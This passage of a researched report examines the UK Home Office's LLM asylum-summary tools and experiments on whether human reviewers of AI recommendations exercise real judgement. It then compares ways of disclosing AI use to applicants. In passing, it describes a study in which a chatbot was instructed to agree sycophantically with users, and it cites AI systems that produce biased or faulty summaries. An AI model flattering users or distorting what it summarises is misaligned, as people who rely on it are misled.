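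The government also has a public register of algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central government departments must use it for tools within its scope, subject to some exemptions. Neither asylum tool is on it. In February 2026 the only Home Office entry was for software that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. When someone asked in a freedom of information request whether the asylum tools would be added, or why not, the Home Office refused to answer, saying the request as a whole would take too much work. It has also withheld the instructions it gives the LLM, citing security, and has released only redacted versions of its data protection assessments.

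When the Home Office announced the rollout in April 2025, it said publicly that AI would "summarise lengthy interview transcripts" without compromising the quality of human decisions, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*. By October 2026, a spokesperson was describing the tools more mildly, telling WIRED that they were "used only to assist in navigating interview records and policy information", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). "Navigating" suggests something like an index that points caseworkers to the right page. But the pilot summaries contained no page references, so unless the Home Office has since added them, caseworkers can't use a summary to navigate the transcript.

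### The minister's answer and the legal opinion

The government's fullest defence is a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), dated 28 April. An MP had asked how the department kept summaries with errors or missing information from reaching caseworkers. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, replied that the tool was "an aid to case working" and that nobody could use it to decide a claim. He said caseworkers had to read all the evidence before deciding, and that routine quality checks covered whether they had considered every document submitted.

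Norris described nothing that would stop a faulty summary before a caseworker read it. For the policy search tool, he mentioned testing by experts and an inbox for reporting errors. The same approach for the summarisation tool, which had just gone live, was still "being set out". Eight days earlier, in another Home Office answer titled *Asylum* (2026), he had responded to a question about error rates by citing the 9% from the pilot, when specialists were still checking every summary.

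In March 2026, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, who worked from public information. They argue that courts expect an especially fair procedure in asylum cases because a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution. A summary may misstate or omit something important, and the applicant is well placed to notice because she supplied the information, but only if she knows the summary exists and can read it. The barristers conclude that she has a right under common law (the law made by judges) to be told that AI is being used and how, and to receive the summary. They think that not telling her is "likely to be unlawful".

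The Home Office could reply that caseworkers have always made notes, and that fairness has never required them to send the notes to applicants. The comparison is reasonable if the caseworker reads the whole transcript and the summary only reminds her of it. The barristers partly agree. On the separate question of whether a caseworker has considered all the relevant facts, they write that "no issue would arise" if she properly considers the full source material. But the comparison fails if she doesn't read the whole transcript, because a caseworker who writes her own notes has at least read what she leaves out.

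The main disagreement is about how caseworkers use the summaries. The barristers suspect that caseworkers rely on them, since a summary would save little time if everyone still studied the whole transcript. The pilot figures only partly support this suspicion. A saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 minutes with it, so on average caseworkers still spent a good deal of time on the transcript. But some could have read every page while others skimmed, and the times were self-reported.

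The barristers also argue that the silence breaches data protection law, which gives people rights to know why their data is being processed, to see it and to correct it. An applicant could ask for her summary under these rights, but she would first have to know it existed. An exemption for immigration control applies only where using these rights would be likely to harm that control, and the barristers don't see how it could apply here.

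They may well be right about the law, but their client opposes the tools and no court appears to have ruled on the argument.

### Since the rollout

After the summarisation tool went live, specialists stopped checking every summary and checked samples instead. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203, of which 22% failed a first assessment, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. At a second stage, specialists examined 56 summaries and failed 30, about 15% of the 203.

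Both figures are higher than the 9% in the pilot, but the tool may not have got worse, because the reviewers may have applied a stricter standard. Nobody outside the Home Office knows how the reviewers picked the sample or what counted as a failure. In the pilot, faulty summaries were withdrawn before caseworkers saw them, whereas most summaries now reach caseworkers unchecked. Open Rights Group estimates that the sample covered 0.3% of about 70,000 cases. The 70,000 looks high, since only about 62,000 cases were awaiting a first decision in September 2025, but the sample would be tiny for any plausible total.

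The policy search tool now gets less scrutiny than it did in April, when Norris told Parliament that expert testing was continuing. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped.

The government also tells all its departments to be open about where they use AI, in guidance called the AI Playbook. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing co-written by an Open Rights Group campaigner, report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles and referred to the pilots when explaining why. The government published the Playbook in February 2025, after the pilots but before the Home Office rolled out either tool.

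Open Rights Group has called on the Home Office to suspend both tools. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, but there is no sign that it will suspend the tools or start telling applicants about them. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the department, has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, but has not confirmed that they will cover the tools.

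No legal challenge to either tool appears to have been reported, and an asylum case from July 2026 shows how hard it would be for an applicant to start one. According to Betty de G.'s *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026), the Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child based on an official note that described their return as safe, but a senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. LLMs are known to invent documents, but people also make up or misremember sources, and it isn't clear that AI was involved. Someone in her position can't easily find out, because the Home Office doesn't tell applicants when it uses AI on their cases.

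### Would the summaries pass the EU's test?

The EU AI Act doesn't bind the Home Office, but its draft guidelines discuss almost the same tool. They exempt "neutral summaries for the file" unless the software adds new elements, assesses credibility, brings in the legal framework or suggests an outcome.

The Home Office tool probably passes on the first point because nobody intends it to invent things. Even a 22% failure rate would therefore not by itself make it high-risk. Nothing published suggests that it assesses credibility or recommends decisions.

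The summaries' link to the legal framework is harder to judge. Caseworkers in the pilot said the summaries oriented them to the "basis of claim", which in asylum work usually means the legal ground, such as religion or political opinion. A summary stating that an applicant fears arrest because her brother belonged to a banned party would be neutral, but putting that sentence under the heading "Political opinion" would arguably be part of the legal analysis. The LLM's instructions would probably settle this, but the Home Office has not published them.

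The words "for the file" are harder to apply to this tool. The Home Office built it to help caseworkers get to know a case faster before deciding it, so the summary is meant for the decision-maker to read. The draft also requires a preparatory task to have very little potential impact on the assessment. The Home Office would say its tool meets this requirement, and it could cite caseworkers' own accounts and a comparison, though the comparison was too small to detect a moderate effect.

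A European asylum office using the same tool would not have to notify applicants under the Act if the summaries passed. Otherwise, the office would have to tell applicants about the tool from December 2027, and a refused applicant could ask what part the tool had played in the decision.

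## What does "a human makes the final decision" tell people?

An applicant who reads that a human makes the final decision learns that software won't reject her on its own. She will probably also infer that someone examined her case and could have decided otherwise. The statement can be true even if both inferences are false. In several experiments, people with the final say shifted their decisions a long way towards the AI's recommendations, although some professionals kept to their own judgement.

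The statement "a human makes the final decision" describes a common arrangement. In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington. But a reader can't tell from it whether the reviewer saw the whole application, a summary or only a score. Some applicants may get no reviewer at all, as in the earlier example of software that ranks 400 applicants, where the recruiter makes every decision but never opens the application ranked 41st.

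A reader also can't tell how long the reviewer took. A reviewer who decides 200 cases in an eight-hour day averages less than two and a half minutes on each.

People also can't learn from this sentence how often reviewers depart from the AI, or whether their managers let them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish jobcentres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could officially override the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). A jobcentre could still have truthfully told a client that an adviser had the final say.

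Reviewers can also feel less free to disagree with a tool than they are. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports interviews with US judges who use a risk assessment tool in bail decisions. Trainers had stressed that the judges kept full discretion, but also that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. One judge took this as a stronger instruction to follow the tool than the trainers had given.

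### When the recommendations are biased

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether human reviewers correct a biased AI. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen candidates for 16 jobs, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian. These four were equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

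Each participant chose once without AI and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers measured how often three existing LLMs preferred White candidates. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
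|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | neither group favoured | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. For low-status jobs, they favoured White candidates 85% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and 14% when it recommended no White candidates.

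The four candidates were equally qualified, so participants could defer to the AI without passing over a better applicant. They might have resisted more otherwise. They were online volunteers with no stake in the result, although their hiring experience made no detectable difference. The researchers dropped the 15% of scenarios in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so the results cover participants who were paying at least some attention.

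The AI also influenced participants who thought little of it. Among those who called its recommendations poor, the chance of favouring White candidates for high-status jobs still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant mostly resisted severe bias that matched a familiar stereotype, such as favouring White candidates for high-status jobs, but their choices moved by about 49 points when the bias went against the stereotype. Like the shoppers who underrated the AI summary, these participants would have given an unreliable account of the AI's influence on them.

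One possible remedy was an implicit association test, a sorting exercise that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it before screening made choices that were about 13% less stereotyped. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no individual comparison was. The result also pools scenarios with and without AI, so it doesn't show that people followed the AI less. Wilson and colleagues also suggest teaching reviewers about AI, but they did not test this. Participants made balanced choices when the AI's recommendations were balanced, so fixing the AI looks more promising than relying on the reviewer.

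### Professionals with the final say

Professionals know more about their cases than online volunteers and have more to lose. The strongest evidence that their final say can be real comes from *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one model's score for each application, chosen at random. A higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

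The officers had the essays and recommendation letters as well as the score, and the university didn't use a cut-off score. An applicant there who inferred that someone had examined her case would have been right. But every application came with a score, so the experiment can't show what officers would have decided without one.

In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience.

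Professionals can also reject much of the advice and still be influenced by it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. Some had no AI, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

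Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Their pay depended on how the chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI.

An institution could present that figure as proof of independent judgement, even though the participants favoured women without AI, neither sex with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. Their own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their decisions as much with AI as without it.

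An override may correct a mistake or introduce one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff at a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges overrode the recommended bail terms to impose harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable White defendants. Lee and colleagues cite both findings. The hotline and the Kentucky courts could both have told people that a human makes the final decision.

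### What a human decision is worth to job seekers

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much applicants care about who decides. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. They varied six features of the systems independently to estimate how much each one raised a system's chance of being chosen.

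| Change to the system | Rise in its chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, after AI suggestions or AI screening, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can ask for a human to look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
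| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Human authority affected participants' choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. Both effects are averages across hypothetical choices, so they don't mean that a typical applicant would trade one for the other. Participants could not refuse both systems, and the appeals and human evaluations required no time or effort from them.

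Applicants didn't value having a human involved more when the AI made more mistakes, as we would expect if they mainly wanted someone to catch its errors. A human was worth 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20%, and 23.9 points at 30%. The researchers think applicants may value human involvement partly for its own sake, perhaps because it conveys respect, but they can't rule out other explanations, such as applicants doubting that the human would catch the errors.

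Participants also made little distinction between a human who decides with suggestions from the AI and a human who decides only among applicants who pass the AI's screening. Only the first can see the applications that the AI would reject, but participants preferred that arrangement by just 3 points, and the margin did not grow with the error rate. They may have reacted mostly to the words "human decides", which appeared in both descriptions.

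### Does token review make a decision seem fairer?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, varied how much the human actually did. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States to read about police deployment, school admissions and the placement of refugees, and to rate the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. Each participant read only one version of the procedure:

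- a human always does their own analysis alongside the algorithm's (5.20);
- a human decides without an algorithm (4.89);
- a human has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm alone (4.84);
- the algorithm decides and nobody can override it (4.64).

People therefore care whether review is genuine. But they still saw a procedure as slightly fairer when a human usually just followed the algorithm than when no human was involved. The difference in perceived fairness between that procedure and purely human decision-making was small enough to be due to chance.

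The researchers told these participants how much the human did, which people who read a typical oversight statement don't know. If those readers imagine a reviewer who always does her own analysis, they could rate an institution with token review as highly for fairness as one with careful review. None of the experiments here tested that directly.

Adding a human supervisor doesn't always make a decision seem fairer. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on loans in which it made no difference. They suggest their own result differs partly because their descriptions specified who decides, not who supervises. The wording of an oversight statement could matter for the same reason, since "with human oversight" commits an institution to less than "a human decides". What people know about the human may matter too. In an experiment with 223 people by Yurrita (2025), the decision-maker's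 profile affected how able the decision-maker seemed, while the type of model and the source of its data did not.

### When a reviewer confirms 98 of 100 recommendations

If a benefits office discloses that its reviewer confirmed 98 of the AI's last 100 recommendations, people still can't tell whether she examined each case and agreed or approved them without checking. Similarly, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this could reflect justified trust or a lack of independent judgement.

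Knowing the AI's accuracy would help show whether a reviewer who confirmed 98 of its 100 recommendations was catching its mistakes. If 2 recommendations were wrong, a perfect reviewer would confirm the other 98. If 10 were wrong, the reviewer let at least 8 mistakes through. But the office may not know the error rate, and for some decisions, such as whom to interview, there may be no agreed right answer.

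Two tests can help. In a blind review, the reviewer records her own decision before she sees the recommendation. In a planted-error test, the office mixes deliberately wrong recommendations into her ordinary work. Here are invented results for three reviewers who each confirm 98 of 100 recommendations in normal work.

| Reviewer | Agrees with the AI in a blind review of 100 similar cases | Overturns, out of 20 planted errors |
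|---|---|---|
| Anna | 97 | 17 |
| Ben | 70 | 1 |
| Clara | 80 | 16 |

Anna reaches almost the same decisions without the AI, so she agrees with it on the merits. Ben would decide 30 of 100 cases differently on his own, but he overturns only two after seeing the AI's recommendations. He also misses nearly every planted error, which would be very unlikely if he were reading the files carefully. If he overturned a random 2% of cases, he would catch three or more of the 20 planted errors in fewer than 1 in 100 such tests.

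Clara's case shows why both tests are needed. The recommendation changes about 18 of her 100 decisions (98 minus 80), which looks like deference. But she catches most of the planted errors, so she is probably going back to the file after reading the recommendation and sometimes changing her mind. If the AI is good, her decisions may improve. As with Clara, most of the judge's decisions in the Wisconsin bail experiment matched the recommendation even when the judge had not seen it.

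The test also needs cases in which the AI is right, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every planted error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both how often people followed wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%, but the cadets showed no similar advantage in accepting correct advice.

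Airports already test screeners with software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, includes regularly planting anomalies where this can't harm anyone. It also suggests periodically testing staff without the system and tracking how often they detect errors and override the system. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) warns that such tests require substantial expertise in running studies with people.

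Another limit of planted errors is that they test only whether reviewers catch mistakes that someone could see from the file. In the resume experiment, every choice between equally qualified candidates was defensible by itself, and the bias appeared only across many choices. To find out whether its recruiters were passing on that kind of bias, an employer would have to compare whom they choose from each group with and without the recommendations.

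## Which kinds of disclosure give people a more accurate picture?

Specific facts that people can check or act on look more promising than longer notices, warnings or explanations. Authors who filled in a form about their AI use reported details that they had otherwise left out, and people who saw a simple accuracy score chose better AI systems. Longer notices, warnings and explanations mostly changed how people felt about the AI. Nobody appears to have tested any of these approaches in notices to job applicants or benefits claimants.

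### Longer notices

For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues recruited 40 people around a research campus to read twelve news articles each. ChatGPT had lightly edited some articles and largely written the others. Everyone read the first four without a disclosure. On the other eight, half the participants saw one line, such as a statement that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The other half saw a paragraph listing the stages where AI had helped, with a statement that a journalist had reviewed everything and an address for reporting errors.

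Readers trusted articles slightly less when the disclosure was a paragraph long, but not when it was a single line. On a 15-point scale, trust averaged 10.3 with no disclosure, 10.4 with one line and 9.9 with the paragraph, and the drop was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles. Readers were willing to subscribe to the outlet in 50% of sessions with no disclosure, 44% with one line and 28% with the paragraph. They also checked the source of more articles when they saw a disclosure, though most said they did so out of interest in the topic.

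The questionnaires did not test what readers thought the AI had done, so the study can't show whether the longer text informed them better. The longer text was also not entirely accurate. For the lightly edited articles, it mentioned "fact-check suggestions", although the researchers had only asked ChatGPT for very small changes.

In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) compared readers' beliefs with the facts. They showed 32 people news articles that were either mostly human-written or mostly AI-written, and disclosed what people and AI had each done in one of four formats: a short text, a menu-based chatbot, a timeline with icons showing whether a person or the AI did each step, or a timeline of production stages that showed details when the reader hovered over it. With all four formats, most people correctly recognised which articles were mostly human-written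 and which were mostly AI-written.

The disclosure format affected how much of an article people attributed to AI. With the icon timeline, the odds that people attributed a larger share of a mostly human-written article to AI were 3.5 to 5 times as high as with the other formats. The timeline of stages made mostly AI-written articles seem more human-written than the text or chatbot disclosures did. Participants rated the icon timeline clearer than the text, even though it misled them more about the mostly human-written articles. An employer that tests its notice only by asking applicants whether it is clear could therefore choose a more misleading version.

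### Warnings and explanations

A warning can change what people think of an AI without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Participants saw either no label, a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

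The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, a reduction in people's certainty of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

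A recruiter who reads "AI summaries may omit information" might likewise trust the summaries less but follow them just as much. The applicant gains even less from a warning because she doesn't read the summary.

More detailed warnings have a similar limit. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a study of health information (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 people saw either a standard disclaimer or cards describing particular risks of LLMs. The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about when to rely on an LLM, except those who already knew more about AI. Even in that group, greater confidence doesn't show that people made better choices.

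Explanations of individual results can also feel more useful than they are. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, then a version with one of three explanations: the features that mattered most, what would have to change for a different result, or the general ranking criteria. The managers judged whether five factual statements about each dashboard were true, false or impossible to tell.

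All three explanations made the dashboard seem more helpful and trustworthy. Understanding was another matter:

- The ranking criteria lowered scores by about half a correct answer out of five, whatever the managers' knowledge of AI.
- The "what if" explanation lowered scores among managers who knew little about AI and made no clear difference to the rest.
- The list of important features helped only managers who rated their own AI knowledge highly. Their average rose from 1.98 to 3.35, but this group had started unusually low, so some of the gain may be chance.

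Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so tiredness might explain some of the declines. Even so, the result for "what if" explanations raises doubts about the EU Court of Justice's suggestion that this kind of explanation could be enough for someone refused by an automated credit check. The managers who did worse with these explanations were those who knew least about AI, and many applicants will know no more.

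Publishing an AI's written reasoning may not give people a more accurate picture. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read such reasoning and tried to work out which steps depended on which. They got 29% right on average, just above chance.

### Forms that ask for the details

*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) presents a web form for researchers who have to disclose AI use in a paper. They rate how much AI helped with each of six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading, and can add notes on what it did and where. The form then generates a statement for them to edit.

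The researchers asked 31 academics to pick a paper they had worked on, write a disclosure unaided, and then use the form. They counted how many of six elements each statement contained: the tool, its version, the purpose, the place in the manuscript, the extent of use, and the authors' responsibility for the result. The average rose from 1.9 unaided to 4.4 with the form. The purpose already appeared in 77% of unaided statements, but the extent of use appeared in only 13%, compared with 74% of statements written with the form.

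Without the form, one author stated that ChatGPT had helped with grammar and that the authors had written all the content. With the form, the same author reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. If the longer statement is right, the shorter one would have seriously misled readers.

A more complete statement may still be wrong. That author's first version named GPT-4o and the second named ChatGPT 5.2, which was also the example in the form. The author may have corrected a mistake or copied the example, and the researchers did not compare the statements with records of actual use. Everyone wrote the unaided statement first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. None of the six elements covers errors or how the AI changed the result.

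Still, the method would transfer easily to employers. They could state on a form whether the AI scores applicants, whether a recruiter opens every application, and whether the recruiter does so before reading the AI's summary. Most employers could do this without an experiment, and applicants would learn far more than they would from "AI summarises applications".

### Figures on quality

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can use information about an AI's quality. Each of 330 participants faced 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether to approve a loan, and could make each one themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. The score was an imperfect guide because a third of the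 bad systems scored as well as the good ones.

People who saw the scores used AI about as often as people who didn't, but they chose better systems. When three of the ten systems were bad, people who saw the scores got about 1.2 more decisions right in every ten. When six were bad, the gain was 0.8, and when nine were bad, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Someone who avoided every low score still had a one in eight chance of choosing a bad system when three were bad, and a three in four chance when nine were.

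A smaller group also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which let them identify the one good system among nine bad ones. They got about three more decisions right in every ten than people who saw only names. Most would have done better by always using the good system, but the group handed over only 57.7% of its decisions.

Participants could choose their AI and learned after each decision whether it had been right, but job applicants can do neither. An error rate is useful to them mainly as a reason to check their own summary, which they can do only if the employer lets them see it.

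### The same notice, written three ways

The invented employer with 1,000 applicants and 50 interview places could describe its AI summaries with a bare task label:

> We use AI to summarise applications.

It could add an oversight statement:

> We use AI to summarise applications. Our recruiters make all interview decisions.

Or it could report what it has measured:

> AI summarises each application. Recruiters use the summaries, usually without opening the full application, to choose 50 people to interview. In a test on 1,000 past applications, using summaries changed who got about 12 of the 50 places. The test was too small to show whether any group gained or lost. Of 200 summaries we checked, 18 left out or misstated something relevant to the job, most often the reason for a career break. You can read your summary in your account and correct it before a recruiter sees it.

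The bare label suggests clerical work, and the oversight statement suggests that a recruiter will read what the applicant wrote. The measured notice corrects both impressions. It covers all five parts of an accurate picture and would show an applicant with a career break what to look for in her summary.

An employer that has not measured the effects of its AI use can still do better than the first two. It could write: "Recruiters usually read only the AI summary. We have not measured how this affects who gets an interview." Applicants would then know that the employer does not know the effect. If it said nothing about the effect, they might assume it was small.

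### What the employer would have to measure

The figure of 12 places comes from comparing recruiters who read summaries with two groups who read full applications. The employer should repeat that comparison for several vacancies and pool the results, because 12 changed places are too few to show who gains and loses.

To measure the error rate, staff have to compare a sample of summaries with the applications. They should record omissions separately from invented details and agree beforehand on what counts as relevant. Unless they publish that standard, outsiders can't interpret the result, as with the Home Office's various failure rates for asylum summaries. The sample size also affects how precise the result is. If 18 of 200 summaries have errors, the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%.

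The employer also needs someone to deal with corrections, and logs of how often recruiters open the full application, because recruiters may not remember accurately.

### Objections to saying more

If a recruiter needs three minutes for a full application and one for a summary, the test would take the three groups about 117 hours for 1,000 applicants, or roughly three working weeks for one person. A large employer can spare that time, especially if it repeats the test only when the software or the recruiters' routine changes. A shop with 30 applicants can't, and it would learn little from so few. Its software supplier could run the test for many customers at once, but the result might not reflect how that shop's manager uses the summaries.

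Trade secrecy is a weak objection to the measured notice, because the notice reveals nothing about how the model works. A supplier may not want its error rate published, but that is not a trade secrecy concern. Showing applicants their summaries does reveal a little about the model, since they could learn what it tends to keep and rewrite their resumes to suit it. Letting applicants correct only factual errors would limit this.

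The evidence on overload is mixed. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), by Prajod, Cools and colleagues, reports eye-tracking data from the same kind of news experiment. One-line disclosures made readers look longer and move their eyes more, perhaps because they left readers with an unanswered question. Detailed disclosures did not, and neither kind increased reported mental effort. But the researchers had told participants to read the disclosures, and still excluded six of the original 40 for missing at least one. Some of the remaining participants expected people to skip long notices, as they do with cookie banners.

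Many participants suggested a short notice with more detail on request. This works only if the short notice contains the important facts, because some people miss hidden details. In Kusters and colleagues' study, 9 of the 32 participants overlooked the details that appeared under the cursor. An employer should therefore put the 12 places in the short notice and link to the method.

People may also misread the numbers. An applicant who sees "24% of interview places" could think she has a 24% chance of losing out because of the AI, when only 12 of the 1,000 applicants lose a place. Counts are easier to understand than percentages, the idea behind Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), cited in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). The applicant might also think the 12 changes are 12 mistakes. The employer could prevent that by adding that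 two groups of recruiters who read every application in full also disagreed with each other on 8 places.

It is harder to stop employers from gaming the test. An employer could run it on a vacancy where summaries hardly matter, or report that 97.6% of applicants were unaffected. Erlei and colleagues note that public report cards in healthcare changed which patients providers accepted, as well as how patients chose providers. A regulator could set the measure in advance and recheck some results. But one of New York's audits used randomly generated scores, which shows that employers can satisfy a fixed formula with meaningless data.

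Finally, employers may fear losing applicants' trust. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. But if the summaries change who gets a quarter of the interview places, some loss of trust may be justified. The main difficulty is that an employer that discloses this effect loses applicants to a competitor that writes only "AI summarises applications". A rule that applied to both would remove the competitor's advantage.

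### When a correction or an audit would help more

The influence figure is of little use to someone who has been rejected, because she can't tell whether she was one of the 12. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that justifying a model's use on a whole population may require very different information from what a person needs to understand and use the decision about her.

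Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that ordinary explanations of an AI decision rarely give the person affected grounds to overturn it. If a bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan with two fewer late payments, she knows what to improve, but not whether the bank was wrong to refuse her. Even a strange explanation shows only that the model makes mistakes about people somewhat like her. They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards: the system had wrong information about her, it ignored information that would have changed the result, or equally good models disagree about her.

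Bad summaries cause the first two problems, and the affected person is often best placed to notice a bad summary. An asylum applicant who can read her summary may see within minutes that it leaves out her brother, which no published error rate could reveal. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU already have some legal rights to this kind of evidence. She can use those rights only if she knows that a summary exists, so she still needs a notice, but one sentence with a link to the summary would be enough.

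She needs time, and perhaps a translator, to use her right to correct the summary. Someone who is ill or afraid of the authorities may not use it. Institutions should therefore also check summaries themselves.

She can't discover the third problem, disagreement between equally good models, by reading her own file. Someone has to run the same files through both models, as researchers did with the university applications, or compare many cases, as was needed to find that one LLM plays down women's care needs. An auditor with access to the system can make these comparisons, which a longer notice can't replace. An audit protects people only if somebody has to act on it, and New York's hiring law, for example, requires no action after a bad result.
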